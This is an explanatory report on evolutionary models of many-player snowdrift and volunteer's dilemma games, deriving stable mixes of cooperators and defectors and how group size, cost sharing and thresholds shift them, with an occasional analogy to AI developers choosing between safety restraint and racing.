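# Evolutionary models of many-player snowdrift games and the stable mix of restrainers and racers

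## The snowdrift game, its many-player form and what an evolutionary model adds

The snowdrift game is a game-theory model of a job that benefits everyone, no matter who does it. Each player would prefer that somebody else do the job, but would rather do it alone than have nobody do it. Game theorists also call it chicken, and biologists call it hawk-dove. Evolutionary models of the game drop the usual assumption that players reason their way to a choice, and instead follow a population in which behaviours with higher payoffs spread. Their main result is that both behaviours, doing the job and leaving it to others, persist in proportions that depend on the payoffs and on how many players meet at a time. The reasoning may also be relevant to companies that develop artificial intelligence, each of which might prefer to leave slowing down for safety to a competitor.

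### Two drivers

A snowdrift blocks two drivers heading home in opposite directions. Each can shovel (cooperate) or stay in the car (defect). Getting home is worth b to each driver, and clearing the road takes c in labour, where b > c > 0. *Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2007) sets out the four payoffs. If both drivers shovel, they split the labour and each earns b − c/2. If only one shovels, that driver earns b − c and the other earns b. If neither shovels, both stay stuck and earn 0.

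With b = 4 and c = 2 these payoffs are 3, 2, 4 and 0. A driver does better by waiting if the other shovels (4 rather than 3) and by shovelling if the other waits (2 rather than 0). The game therefore has two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning pairs of definite choices from which neither driver gains by switching alone. In each, one driver shovels and the other waits, but the payoffs don't determine which driver shovels.

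In another equilibrium, both drivers randomise. If the other driver shovels with probability p, shovelling earns b − c + pc/2 on average and waiting earns pb. These payoffs are equal when p = (b − c)/(b − c/2), which is 2/3 in the example. Each driver then expects about 2.67, less than the 3 that each would earn if both shovelled, because one time in nine neither does. Agreeing on roles beforehand avoids this loss. In a worked example of the game of chicken in *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property*, from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a player who acts alone gets 6 and the other gets 10. Each expects 8 if both let a common signal, such as a coin toss, decide who acts. If they randomise independently, each expects 7.33, again with a one-in-nine chance that nobody acts.

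The better-known prisoner's dilemma differs from the snowdrift game in the order of the two lowest payoffs. In the version that Zheng and colleagues use for comparison, a lone cooperator gets −c, a lone defector b, two cooperators b − c each and two defectors 0. Game theorists label the four payoffs T (defecting against a cooperator), R (both cooperate), S (cooperating against a defector) and P (both defect). The order is T > R > P > S in the prisoner's dilemma and T > R > S > P in the snowdrift game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player therefore does worst by cooperating alone, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. In the snowdrift game, the worst outcome for a player is that neither cooperates.

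The drivers' game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the drift is deep enough that c is larger than b but smaller than 2b. The cost of clearing the road alone is then greater than the benefit of getting home, but sharing the work is still better than staying stuck. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (2024) puts the border between the two games at r = 1, where r = c/b is the cost-to-benefit ratio. Zheng and colleagues mention the difficulty of measuring payoffs, or even ranking them, as a reason for doubting that the prisoner's dilemma is the right general model of cooperation. The same difficulty applies to the snowdrift game, because an observer who cannot rank S against P cannot tell which of the two games the players are in.

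### Many drivers at a crossroads

The biologist W. D. Hamilton compared two-person games to a headache and many-person games to sea-sickness. Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009) quote him in *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*, then describe a crossroads where N drivers meet. One driver is enough to clear the snow. If k drivers share the shovelling, each of them earns b − c/k and everyone else earns b. If nobody shovels, everyone earns 0. Zheng and colleagues, who had proposed the same payoffs earlier, give as examples a bridge or a school in a small remote community, and a student common room that needs cleaning.

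For a group of five with b = 4 and c = 2, a driver's prospects are these:

| Others who shovel | Payoff from shovelling | Payoff from waiting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 4 | −0.67 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 4 | −0.4 |

The last column gives the gain function, which is a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's for each number of cooperators among the other N − 1 players. It is positive only in the top row, where none of the others cooperates. A group of N drivers therefore has N equilibria in pure strategies, each with exactly one shoveller, so the drivers have even more ways than before to disagree about who should shovel.

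The group as a whole earns Nb − c, or 18 in the example, whenever anybody shovels. Extra shovellers share the work without changing this total, so the group does worse only when nobody shovels. This result assumes that one person can do the job and that helpers can divide the work without adding to it. Either assumption may fail outside the model.

In the many-player prisoner's dilemma, which experimental economists study as the public goods game, players pay into a common pot, the pot grows by some factor, and everyone receives an equal share. A contributor gets back less from his own contribution than he put in, so he would earn more by keeping the money, however many others contribute. Souza and colleagues point out that the benefit in this game grows with the number of contributors, whereas the drivers' benefit is all or nothing.

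The economist Schelling (1973) had already set out the general picture in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. He studied either-or choices in which a person's payoff depends only on how many others choose each way, and plotted the payoff from each choice against the number of others who cooperate. In his many-person prisoner's dilemma, the curve for defecting is always higher. If the curve for cooperating is raised until the two cross, with cooperating the better choice when few others cooperate, the crossing point becomes a stable equilibrium at which some people cooperate and some do not.

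Schelling pointed out that where both curves slope upward, everybody at that equilibrium would gain if a few more people cooperated, but people who were already cooperating may respond by stopping, which cancels the gain. One of his examples is carrying a tow cable in the car. Towing a stranded car takes only one cable between two cars, so not every driver has to carry one. If drivers can see how common cables are, the number who carry one settles where the curves cross, and drivers are then exactly as well off as if all of them had bought a cable.

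Taylor and Ward (1982), in *Chickens, Whales and Lumpy Goods*, brought many-player chicken into political science. They considered resources such as lakes and fisheries, which people can exploit without much harm up to a critical level, but which lose their value catastrophically beyond it.

### From reasoning to spreading

The game with N drivers has too many equilibria, and ordinary game theory gives no way to choose among them. An evolutionary model instead starts with a large population of Z players, each of whom has a behaviour, either cooperating or defecting. Groups of N form at random, play the game once and dissolve. Behaviours that earned more become more common, and the process repeats with new groups. No player has to know the payoffs or guess what the others will do.

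Many snakes wrestle with rivals without using their fangs, and fighting mule deer hold off when an opponent turns and exposes its flank. Biologists used to explain such restraint by the good of the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) sought an explanation in the advantage to the individual animal. To do so, they defined the evolutionarily stable strategy. If most of a population adopts such a strategy, no mutant strategy brings higher reproductive success.

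They simulated 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies. Two of these were Hawk, which always fights dangerously, and Mouse, which never does and retreats at its opponent's first dangerous move. A Mouse earned 29 on average against another Mouse and 19.5 against a Hawk, while a Hawk earned 80 against a Mouse and −19.5 against another Hawk. These payoffs rank in the same order as in the snowdrift game, with Mouse as the cooperator. Each strategy earns more than the other when it is rare, so neither can take over from the other.

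With all five strategies included, however, the simulation favoured a different one, Retaliator, which fights by the conventions until its opponent breaks them. The coexistence of two behaviours therefore depends on no others being available. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) gives the familiar two-strategy version. If V is the value of the prize, D is the harm from an injury, and D exceeds V, the stable frequency of escalated fighting is V/D. In a recollection published by Web of Stories, Maynard Smith credited Price with the idea and said the names came from Chicago during the Vietnam War, when people often talked of hawks and doves.

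Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied the equation of motion, which later writers call the replicator equation. In it, the share of a behaviour grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. With two behaviours and a share x of cooperators, this becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D),

where f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors over all the groups in which they might find themselves. Taylor and Jonker had two mechanisms in mind. Successful individuals may leave more offspring who behave as they do, or individuals may switch to behaviours that are doing well.

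Zheng and colleagues simulated a version of switching with 2,000 players. At each step, one player meets a random group and collects a payoff, and a second player does the same in another random group. If the second earned more, the first copies the second's behaviour with a probability equal to the difference in payoff divided by b. Players only have to compare two payoffs and sometimes imitate.

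Both ends of the scale are unstable under the replicator equation. A rare cooperator in a population of defectors has to shovel alone and earns b − c, while nearly all defectors earn 0, so cooperators increase. A rare defector among cooperators earns b, while they earn b − c/N, so defectors increase. In between lies a share x* at which both earn the same and to which the population returns after a small disturbance. This is the stable mix. For any game between two players, *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game* (2015) derives the exact requirement, S > P together with T > R, and the share that results:

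x* = (S − P)/((S − P) + (T − R)).

With the drivers' payoffs, this is (b − c)/(b − c/2), which equals two-thirds when b = 4 and c = 2, as before. For larger groups, x* solves an equation of degree N.

### What a "mix" can mean

A stable mix of, say, 40 percent cooperators could occur in three different kinds of population. Every player might choose at random, cooperating 40 percent of the time. Alternatively, 40 percent of the players might always cooperate and the rest never do. Or the players might have settled roles, with each one cooperating or not depending on some feature of the situation.

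Maynard Smith and Price already allowed for both randomising players and fixed types, and Taylor and Jonker remarked that their mathematics does not distinguish between the two. *The Effect of a Random Drift on Mixed and Pure Strategies* (2007) shows a line of fixed points for a game of this kind, so randomisers and fixed types can coexist in many different proportions with the same overall frequency of cooperation.

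Players can settle into fixed roles only if they can perceive some difference between them, which the basic model leaves out. Maynard Smith and Parker considered contests in which one animal found the resource and the other came later. If both know who came first, "escalate if owner, retreat if latecomer" is stable, and so is the reverse convention, but the randomising mix no longer is. The cue works even if it has nothing to do with strength or need. For contests of endurance in which one side has more to gain, they found that it can be stable for either side to be the one that persists, but that a population that starts out ignoring the difference moves to the convention in which the animal with more to gain persists.

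Payoffs are also distributed differently. At the stable mix, cooperators and defectors get the same average payoff, since otherwise the behaviour with the higher payoff would still be spreading. Under settled roles, the driver who shovels gets b − c and the other gets b in every round, and the one who shovels cannot do better by stopping, because the road would stay blocked. But settled roles ensure that somebody always shovels, whereas groups of randomisers or of randomly matched fixed types will occasionally have nobody who does.

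### Restrainers and racers

When the players are AI developers, the cooperator is a restrainer, which holds back for the sake of safety, and the defector is a racer, which does not. The cost c is the ground a restrainer loses to its competitors. The benefit b is whatever its restraint secures for all developers, racers included, such as a lower chance of a disaster that would hurt them all. Someone who observed an industry of one restrainer and four racers only once could not tell which sort of mix it was, because the restrainer might be a firm that always holds back, a firm whose turn it happened to be, or the firm that everyone has come to expect will hold back.

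The translation depends mainly on one condition, that a developer does better by restraining when all the others race than by racing too. This is S > P again, or b > c. Racing must also be the better choice when somebody else restrains, which is easier to believe. The first condition is demanding because a lone restrainer must achieve something worth more to it than the ground it gives up. If its restraint makes no difference while the others race on, it loses c and gains nothing, like the lone cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma, and the argument for a stable mix fails. One driver with a shovel can clear the whole road, but it is an open question whether one developer that slows down can do anything comparable.

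## The stable mix in a very large population, and how group size shifts it

A driver at the crossroads gains by shovelling only if nobody else does. Whether shovelling is worthwhile on average therefore depends on how often the other drivers all stay in their cars, which depends on how common shovellers are in the population. Zheng and colleagues used this to derive an equation for the stable mix. They assumed a population so large that picking one player for a group doesn't change the odds for the next pick. The result changes if the job needs several shovellers or if the population is small.

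### Average payoffs in random groups

Suppose that a share x of the population cooperates, and that a player meets N − 1 others at random. The number j of cooperators among these others follows the binomial distribution,

P(j) = C(N−1, j) x^j (1 − x)^(N−1−j),

where C(N−1, j) is the number of ways to choose j players out of N − 1. To get the average payoff of each behaviour, Zheng and colleagues multiply the payoff for each j by P(j) and add up the results.

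For a defector the sum is short. A defector earns b unless all N − 1 others defect too, which happens with probability (1 − x)^(N−1). The average payoff is therefore

f_D = b[1 − (1 − x)^(N−1)].

A cooperator always gets b, but pays a share of c that depends on how many others help. Zheng and colleagues find the average share by integrating the binomial formula, and simple bookkeeping leads to the same answer. A group of N bears the cost c if it has at least one cooperator, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − x)^N, and otherwise bears no cost. The average group has Nx cooperators, and they carry the whole cost between them. Dividing one by the other gives the average cost per cooperator, so

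f_C = b − c[1 − (1 − x)^N]/(Nx).

The difference between the two payoffs is

f_C − f_D = b(1 − x)^(N−1) − c[1 − (1 − x)^N]/(Nx).

The first term is what cooperating brings the cooperator. It makes a difference only if nobody else in the group cooperates, and then it is worth b. The second term is what cooperating costs on average. At the stable mix the two terms are equal, and multiplying both by Nx/b gives the condition

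N x(1 − x)^(N−1) = r[1 − (1 − x)^N].

The left side is the probability that a random group contains exactly one cooperator. The bracket on the right is the probability that it contains at least one. At the stable mix, then, a fraction r of the groups that get the job done have a single cooperator. With r = 0.5, one driver has shovelled alone in half of the groups that get home. (The value x = 0 also satisfies the condition, but only because of the multiplication by x. The payoffs aren't equal there.)

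The sociologists Weesie and Franzen had found the same equation nine years earlier, without any evolution, in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (1998). They studied a single play of a game in which one volunteer is enough to provide a benefit for everyone and volunteers split the cost. They looked for the probability of volunteering that leaves a rational player indifferent between the two choices when everybody else volunteers with that same probability. A probability and a population share enter the averages in the same way, so both approaches lead to the same polynomial. The evolutionary model therefore gives the same number, but it adds a reason to expect that number from players who have never calculated it, provided that the population moves towards it.

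### Movement towards the mix from both sides

Under the replicator equation, the share of cooperators grows whenever they earn more than defectors. To see when they do, Zheng and colleagues in effect divide the payoff difference by c(1 − x)^(N−1), which is positive and so leaves the sign alone. With z = x/(1 − x), the number of cooperators per defector, cooperators earn more exactly when

Σ C(N−1, j) z^j/(j + 1) < (b − c)/c,

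where the sum runs from j = 1 to N − 1. For five drivers with b = 4 and c = 2, so that r = 0.5, this becomes

2z + 2z² + z³ + z⁴/5 < 1.

Every term on the left grows with z, so the left side rises from 0, when there are no cooperators, and passes 1 only once, at z ≈ 0.352 (x ≈ 0.261). Cooperators earn more and spread when their share x is below 0.261, and defectors do when it is above. The same argument works for any N and any r between 0 and 1, so there is always exactly one interior resting point, and it is stable.

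The payoffs on either side of the stable mix push the population back towards it. If 20 percent of drivers shovel, the probability that a driver's four companions all wait is 0.41. Shovelling then earns 2.66 on average and waiting earns 2.36, so shovelling spreads. If 35 percent shovel, that probability drops to 0.18, and shovelling earns 2.99 against 3.29 for waiting. Both groups earn more than at 20 percent, but drivers who wait have gained more from the extra shovelling than those who shovel, so waiting spreads.

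### Larger groups

The table shows the stable mix for r = 0.5, calculated for this report from the condition above, with payoffs given as multiples of b. In this mix, cooperators and defectors earn the same average payoff. Full cooperation would pay everyone b − c/N.

| Group size N | Share of cooperators x* | Cooperators per group, N x* | Chance that a group has none | Average payoff | Payoff under full cooperation | Shortfall |
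|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1.33 | 0.11 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.442 | 1.33 | 0.17 | 0.688 | 0.833 | 0.145 |
| 5 | 0.261 | 1.30 | 0.22 | 0.701 | 0.900 | 0.199 |
| 10 | 0.128 | 1.28 | 0.25 | 0.709 | 0.950 | 0.241 |
| Very large | near 0 | 1.26 | 0.285 | 0.715 | 1.000 | 0.285 |

The share of cooperators falls almost in inverse proportion to group size, so the average number of cooperators per group hardly changes. If two-thirds of the players in a group of ten cooperated, cooperating would no longer be worthwhile. A cooperator would hardly ever be the only one, and so would almost always be contributing to something that would have happened anyway.

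Peña and Nöldeke (2018), in *Group size effects in social evolution*, proved that the fall in x* isn't peculiar to these payoffs. Write g_N(x) for f_C − f_D in groups of size N. They use the identity

g_N(x) = g_(N+1)(x) − (x/N) g′_(N+1)(x),

in which the prime stands for the slope with respect to x. At the stable mix for groups of N + 1, the difference g_(N+1) is zero and its slope is negative, because cooperators are ahead just below the mix and behind just above it. The right side is then positive. At that same share of cooperators, players in groups of N would still earn more by cooperating, so the smaller groups must have their stable mix at a higher share.

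The proof requires that a player's payoff depend on how many others cooperate, and not directly on how many players there are. The drivers' game meets this requirement, since b stays the same however many cars are waiting and the cost of shovelling with one helper is c/2 in any group. Weesie and Franzen state the same condition for their results. The condition is easy to overlook when applying the model. For example, if five more developers enter an industry and a restrainer therefore loses more ground to its competitors, c has changed along with N, and the table no longer applies.

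The share of cooperators is lower in larger groups, but these groups also have more people who might volunteer. Weesie and Franzen proved that the extra people never make up for the lower willingness of each, so more groups go without a volunteer. For r = 0.4, they calculated that each person volunteers with probability 0.75, 0.40 and 0.20 in groups of two, four and eight, and that the group gets the benefit with probability 0.94, 0.87 and 0.83. For r = 0.8, the probabilities of volunteering are 0.33, 0.13 and 0.06, and the probabilities of getting the benefit are 0.55, 0.43 and 0.39.

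For r = 0.5, the chance that nobody in the group cooperates rises from 0.11 in pairs to 0.25 in groups of ten. It equals the chance that none of a player's N − 1 companions cooperates, multiplied by the chance that the player defects too, 1 − x*. The first factor, which is the one that matters to a player's decision, falls slightly, from 0.333 to 0.291, but the second rises from a third to 0.87.

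The same two probabilities explain why the column of average payoffs rises slightly as N grows, even though more groups fail. A defector's average payoff is b times the chance that at least one companion cooperates, b[1 − (1 − x*)^(N−1)], and this chance rises slightly. Cooperators earn the same as defectors, so they gain too. Across the whole group, each member's average share of the cost c in a success is smaller because c is spread over more people, and this saving slightly outweighs the loss from the additional failures.

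The payoff that the players could have had increases much faster. A group earns Nb − c in total whenever anyone cooperates, so the average payoff at any mix is (b − c/N) times the chance that the group has at least one cooperator. The shortfall is (b − c/N) times the chance that it has none. This shortfall almost triples, from 0.083b in pairs to 0.241b in groups of ten.

Full cooperation, settled roles or a lottery would each close this gap. Weesie and Franzen point out that, beforehand, all players would rather commit to a fair lottery among the whole group than to one among those who happen to volunteer. Without such a commitment, the stable mix still gives each player more than b − c, which any player can secure by always cooperating. With r = 0.5, that guaranteed amount is 0.5b, while the stable mix gives the 0.67b to 0.72b shown in the table.

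For restrainers and racers, how often a group has no restrainers matters more than x* itself. A group of five developers drawn from a large population with r = 0.5 would include 1.3 restrainers on average, but about 22 percent of such groups would consist entirely of racers. Adding developers on the same terms would make an all-racer group more likely, even though the average number of restrainers would barely change.

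Lower costs raise the share of cooperators, but in large groups most players cooperate only when the cost is very low. Setting x = 1/2 in the condition gives r = N/(2^N − 1), so half the players cooperate at r = 0.67 in pairs, 0.16 in groups of five, and 0.0098 in groups of ten. In that last case, the benefit to each player is about a hundred times the entire cost of the job. Souza and colleagues plotted the stable mix for benefits of up to 50 times the cost. Even at 50 times, the condition gives a cooperator share of only about 45 percent in groups of ten.

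### The limit of very large groups

As N grows, x* shrinks towards zero while the product N x* approaches a fixed number, here called L. To find it, replace x in the condition by L/N. For large N, both (1 − L/N)^N and (1 − L/N)^(N−1) approach e^(−L), so the condition becomes L e^(−L) = r(1 − e^(−L)), or

(r + L)e^(−L) = r.

*The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* gives this as r = L/(e^L − 1), and Weesie and Franzen give it as e^L − (b/c)L = 1. All three equations are equivalent. As L increases, L/(e^L − 1) falls steadily from 1 to 0, so there is exactly one solution for every r between 0 and 1.

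For r = 0.5, the mean number of cooperators in a very large group is L ≈ 1.256. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many times a rare event happens when there are many opportunities for it. The chance of no cooperator is e^(−L), or about 0.285, while the chances of exactly one and of two or more are each about 0.358. A crowd of a thousand people and a crowd of a million are nearly equally likely to have no cooperator, as long as b and c are the same for each person in both.

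Zheng and colleagues also offer a simple formula for large groups,

x* = 2(1 − r)/[(N − 1)(2 − r)].

It correctly shows x* falling as 1/N, but its values can be far too low. For r = 0.5 and N = 10, it gives 0.074, while the exact condition gives 0.128.

The error arises because Zheng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that x* is small, which is true in large groups, and keeping only the terms proportional to x. This replaces a defector's chance of having at least one cooperator among N − 1 companions with (N − 1)x, the sum of their separate chances. The sum counts a group with two cooperators twice, which matters little only if such groups are rare. At the true mix for groups of ten, the sum is 1.15, which is too large to be a probability, while the actual chance is 0.71. The approximation requires N x* to be small, but x* shrinks only as fast as N grows, so N x* stays too large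 even in large groups.

If 7.4 percent of players cooperated in groups of ten, cooperators would earn 0.64b and defectors 0.50b. The share of cooperators would therefore keep rising, so 0.074 is not an equilibrium.

The formula becomes more accurate as r approaches 1, where cooperators are so scarce that two of them rarely meet. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* points out that it is valid only when r is close to 1. The next table (again calculated for this report) compares the two values of N x* in very large groups.

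| Cost-to-benefit ratio r | N x* from the exact limit | N x* from the simple formula | Chance that a group has no cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.66 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.67 | 0.285 |
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

At r = 0.2 the formula underestimates the share of cooperators by two-thirds. In pairs it is exact for every r, because the payoff difference between the two behaviours is then linear in x and the approximation drops no terms. Checking the formula against the familiar two-player result therefore would not reveal the error in larger groups.

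The last column also shows that very large groups fail more often as the cost rises, from 7 percent of the time when the job costs a fifth of one player's benefit to 65 percent when it costs four-fifths.

### The simulations and what they can confirm

Zheng and colleagues checked the exact condition by simulating players who copy better earners, starting from randomly assigned behaviours. For groups of two, three, five and ten, they averaged 100 runs of 2,000 players and 100,000 steps for each value of r, or about 50 chances to switch per player. To follow the decline of x* over a wider range of group sizes, at r = 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, they averaged 10 runs of 5,000 players and 10 million steps, or about 2,000 chances per player. The simulated shares agreed well with the exact condition in both cases.

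The agreement between the simulation and the replicator equation was not obvious in advance. The equation compares the average payoffs f_C and f_D, as though everyone had played many rounds before anyone switched strategies. In the simulation, players compare results from one round each, which depend heavily on luck. A defector can earn b in one group and nothing in the next. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* noted that this difference didn't seem to affect the outcome, and described a firmer mathematical explanation as an open problem.

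Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, then supplied one, which he describes as elementary and not rigorous. Suppose a cooperator and a defector are picked for comparison, and each is equally likely to be the one who may switch. If the cooperator earned more in that round, only the defector can change, with a probability proportional to the difference. If the defector earned more, only the cooperator can. Either way, the expected movement towards cooperation is proportional to the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's. Averaging this difference over all possible rounds gives the difference between the average payoffs, so in an infinite population the copying rule becomes the replicator equation, apart from a change in the unit of time.

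In the five-driver example, players at the stable mix keep switching in both directions, but the switches cancel and the proportions stay the same. A defector has a lucky round with probability 0.70 and then earns more than any cooperator can. An unlucky defector earns nothing. Unlucky defectors are much more likely to copy a cooperator than cooperators are to copy a lucky defector, but there are fewer of them. Overall, a cooperator who may switch and is compared with a random defector switches with a probability of about 0.21, and so does a defector compared with a random cooperator.

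This cancelling requires the chance of copying to be proportional to the payoff difference. Fontanari shows that if the relationship is curved, comparing single rounds does not lead to the replicator equation. One example is the widely used Fermi rule, under which players sometimes copy those who earned less.

Given Fontanari's result, a simulation of this kind must agree with the exact condition if the population is large enough and the run is long enough. Agreement therefore indicates that Zheng and colleagues made no mistake in the algebra or the program, and that a few thousand players are enough for the infinite-population equation to be a good approximation. The simulations could also have revealed the simple formula's error, because groups of ten at r = 0.5 settle near 0.128, not near the formula's 0.074. But Zheng and colleagues compared their simulations with curves from the exact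 condition. They also added a line for the 1/N decline, a test the simple formula would have passed because it has the right slope and only the wrong height.

The simulation and the equation use the same payoffs, random groups and tendency to copy whoever earned more, so their agreement is not evidence that these assumptions hold for real drivers or companies. Only observations of actual players can test the assumptions.

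## How payoff rules and varying group sizes change the mix

In the drivers' game, one player can do the job alone, helpers divide a fixed cost, each player's benefit doesn't depend on group size, and every group has exactly N members. Other jobs may not meet one of these assumptions, which changes the gain function (a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's). The stable mix may then move or disappear, or the population may have a second resting point where nobody cooperates.

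### Counting stable mixes from plus and minus signs

Let d_k be the gain when k of the other N − 1 players cooperate. In the drivers' game, d_0 is b − c, and the later gains are −c/2, −c/3 and so on down to −c/N. A player in random groups gets an average of these values,

g(x) = Σ C(N−1, k) x^k (1 − x)^(N−1−k) d_k,

which is the difference f_C − f_D again. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013), in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, use the signs of the d_k to find out how many resting points the population has, without solving for any of them.

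When cooperators are rare, a player's companions nearly always all defect, so g has the same sign as d_0. When cooperators are common, g has the same sign as the last gain. (If one of these gains is zero, the nearest nonzero gain determines the sign.) In between, the number of zeros of g equals the number of sign changes in the list of gains, or is smaller by an even number. This follows from Descartes' rule of signs for the positive roots of a polynomial, because dividing g by (1 − x)^(N−1), as before, leaves a polynomial in z = x/(1 − x) whose coefficients have the same signs as the gains.

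If the gains change sign once, from positive to negative, there is exactly one stable mix. The drivers' gains do this whenever b > c, and so do the gains under any other positive costs, provided that a lone cooperator comes out ahead. This holds even if helpers get in each other's way, so that each helper's cost rises with the number of helpers. If the gains change sign once from negative to positive, the one interior resting point is unstable, and the population ends up as all defectors or all cooperators. In the standard public goods game all the gains are negative, so cooperation dies out.

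A stable mix can also arise when the benefit grows with each cooperator, but each adds less than the one before. Suppose cooperating costs c, and the first cooperator adds 1.5c to everybody's payoff, the second 0.75c, the third 0.375c, and so on, halving each time. The first cooperator gains 0.5c by acting and the second would lose 0.25c, so the net gain from cooperating changes sign once, from positive to negative. In groups of five, the stable mix has about 19 percent cooperators. If each cooperator added more than the one before, any change of sign would be from negative to positive, and there would be no stable mix. For AI developers, the equivalent question is whether the first restrainer lowers the risk of disaster more than later ones do, or whether restraint achieves little until most developers join in.

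### Full costs and growing benefits

Shovellers split the work, but some costs cannot be split. An animal that gives an alarm call draws the predator's attention to itself, even if another animal is calling too. Chen, Gross and Dieckmann (2013), in *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas*, study this version, in which every volunteer pays the full c. The gains are then b − c followed by −c every time, and the average gain is b(1 − x)^(N−1) − c. Setting it to zero gives a formula that needs no computer:

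x* = 1 − r^(1/(N−1)).

The benefit per head, b, might also be proportional to N, with c unchanged, if the job protects something that grows with the number of members. The table compares these two variants with the drivers' game. All three start from r = 0.5 in pairs, and in the last variant r falls to 1/N in groups of N.

| Group size N | x*, cost split | x*, full cost each | x*, cost split and b growing with N | No cooperator, cost split | No cooperator, full cost each | No cooperator, b growing with N |
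|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.261 | 0.159 | 0.464 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.128 | 0.074 | 0.322 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.063 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.002 |

(The 0.074 for full costs matches the value that the inaccurate approximation of Zheng and colleagues gave for split costs. This is a coincidence.)

With full costs there are fewer cooperators, and groups fail about twice as often. Cooperators earn b − c whatever the others do. Defectors earn the same at the stable mix, so everybody gets b − c, the same as under full cooperation. Schelling's drivers with their tow cables were in this position.

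When the benefit grows with the group, the number of cooperators also grows, but slowly. Groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 have on average 3.2, 6.3 and 9.1 cooperators. Setting r = 1/N in the large-group equation L/(e^L − 1) = r gives e^L − 1 = NL, so L grows only a little faster than the logarithm of N. The share of cooperators still falls, but a few extra cooperators are enough to make failure very unlikely. Larger groups therefore fail less often, the opposite of what happens when b is fixed.

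### Jobs that need several people

A single driver may be too slow to clear the road before it snows again. In Souza and colleagues' threshold version of the game, a group gets the benefit only if at least M members cooperate. If k ≥ M members cooperate, each cooperator contributes c/k, as before. If fewer cooperate, each cooperator contributes c/M and gets nothing. Their examples include building a church and piling up sandbags before a flood.

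Take three drivers, two of whom must shovel, with b = 4 and c = 2. A driver who shovels alone wastes 1. If one other driver is shovelling, joining in costs 1 and opens the road, for a gain of 3. If both others are shovelling, joining in only costs 0.67. The gains −1, +3 and −0.67 change sign twice, and the average gain is

g(x) = −1 + 8x − 7.67x².

Cooperators and defectors earn the same when the fraction of cooperators, x, is about 0.145 or 0.898. Between these values cooperators earn more and spread, and outside them defectors do. The upper value is therefore a stable mix, and the lower one is an unstable threshold. The outcome now depends on the starting mix, which it did not when one shoveller was enough. A population with 20 percent cooperators climbs to about 90 percent, but one with 10 percent loses all its cooperators.

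If the population reaches the stable mix, it does better than with the easier job, where one shoveller is enough. About 97 percent of groups succeed, compared with 83 percent, and players earn 0.81b on average, compared with 0.69b.

Souza and colleagues found that the share of cooperators in the stable mix rises with the threshold M, and they attribute this to the smaller cost each cooperator bears. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues found the same rise when every cooperator bears the full cost. Another reason is that a cooperator makes a difference only if exactly M − 1 others cooperate, and when M is higher, this happens most often when cooperators are more common. The unstable point rises for the same reason, so a population needs to start with more cooperators to reach the stable mix.

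If the cost is too high, both points disappear and everybody defects. For three drivers with a threshold of two, this happens when r exceeds about 1.10. Cooperation can therefore persist even if the whole job costs slightly more than it is worth to any one player, which is impossible when a single player must be willing to do it alone. Souza and colleagues proved that such a critical ratio exists for every threshold between 1 and N, and Peña and colleagues extended the proof to costs of any shape. If all N players are needed, the gains change sign only once, from negative to positive, so no stable mix exists. In groups of three drivers with r = 0.5, everyone would end up shovelling if more than 41 percent of the population did so at the start, and otherwise nobody would.

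The trap at zero exists because cooperators spend effort even when they fail. Peña and colleagues also consider a version from economics in which cooperators spend effort only if the threshold is met. The first gain in the three-driver example then becomes 0 instead of −1, which leaves a single sign change, from positive to negative. The unstable point disappears, and the stable mix is almost unchanged, at 0.90. A pledge to slow AI development would work this way if it took effect only once enough developers had signed, as long as signing by itself put them at no disadvantage.

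Rewarding volunteers can also remove the trap. In Chen and colleagues' model, the volunteers in each group share a sum δ = pNc, where Nc is the cost if everyone volunteered and p is a fraction. When the threshold is above one, a lone volunteer cannot meet it but still collects all of δ. Volunteering alone is therefore worthwhile once δ exceeds c, or equivalently once p exceeds 1/N, and all-defection is then no longer stable. A moderate reward may leave the population in a second stable mix with few volunteers, while a larger one leads to a single mix from every starting point. In very large groups with few volunteers, the fraction who volunteer approaches p, because each volunteer's part of the reward then just covers the cost.

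With such a reward, larger groups can have a higher share of volunteers. In some cases, the share jumps when groups grow past a certain size and stays high when they shrink again. But these comparisons hold p fixed, so the total reward that somebody has to provide grows in proportion to the group.

### Contributions of any size

So far, players could only shovel or wait, but in many situations they can vary how much they contribute. A yeast cell, for example, can produce more or less of an enzyme that digests sugar for all the cells around it. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004), in *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, asked whether two distinct types would appear if everyone started with the same contribution and contributions changed only in small steps.

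An online tutorial by one of them, Hauert (2004), *The origin of cooperators and defectors*, goes through the case of two players. A player who invests u against a partner who invests v earns B(u + v) − C(u), where B is the benefit from the total investment and C is the cost of one's own. The simplest interesting functions are quadratic:

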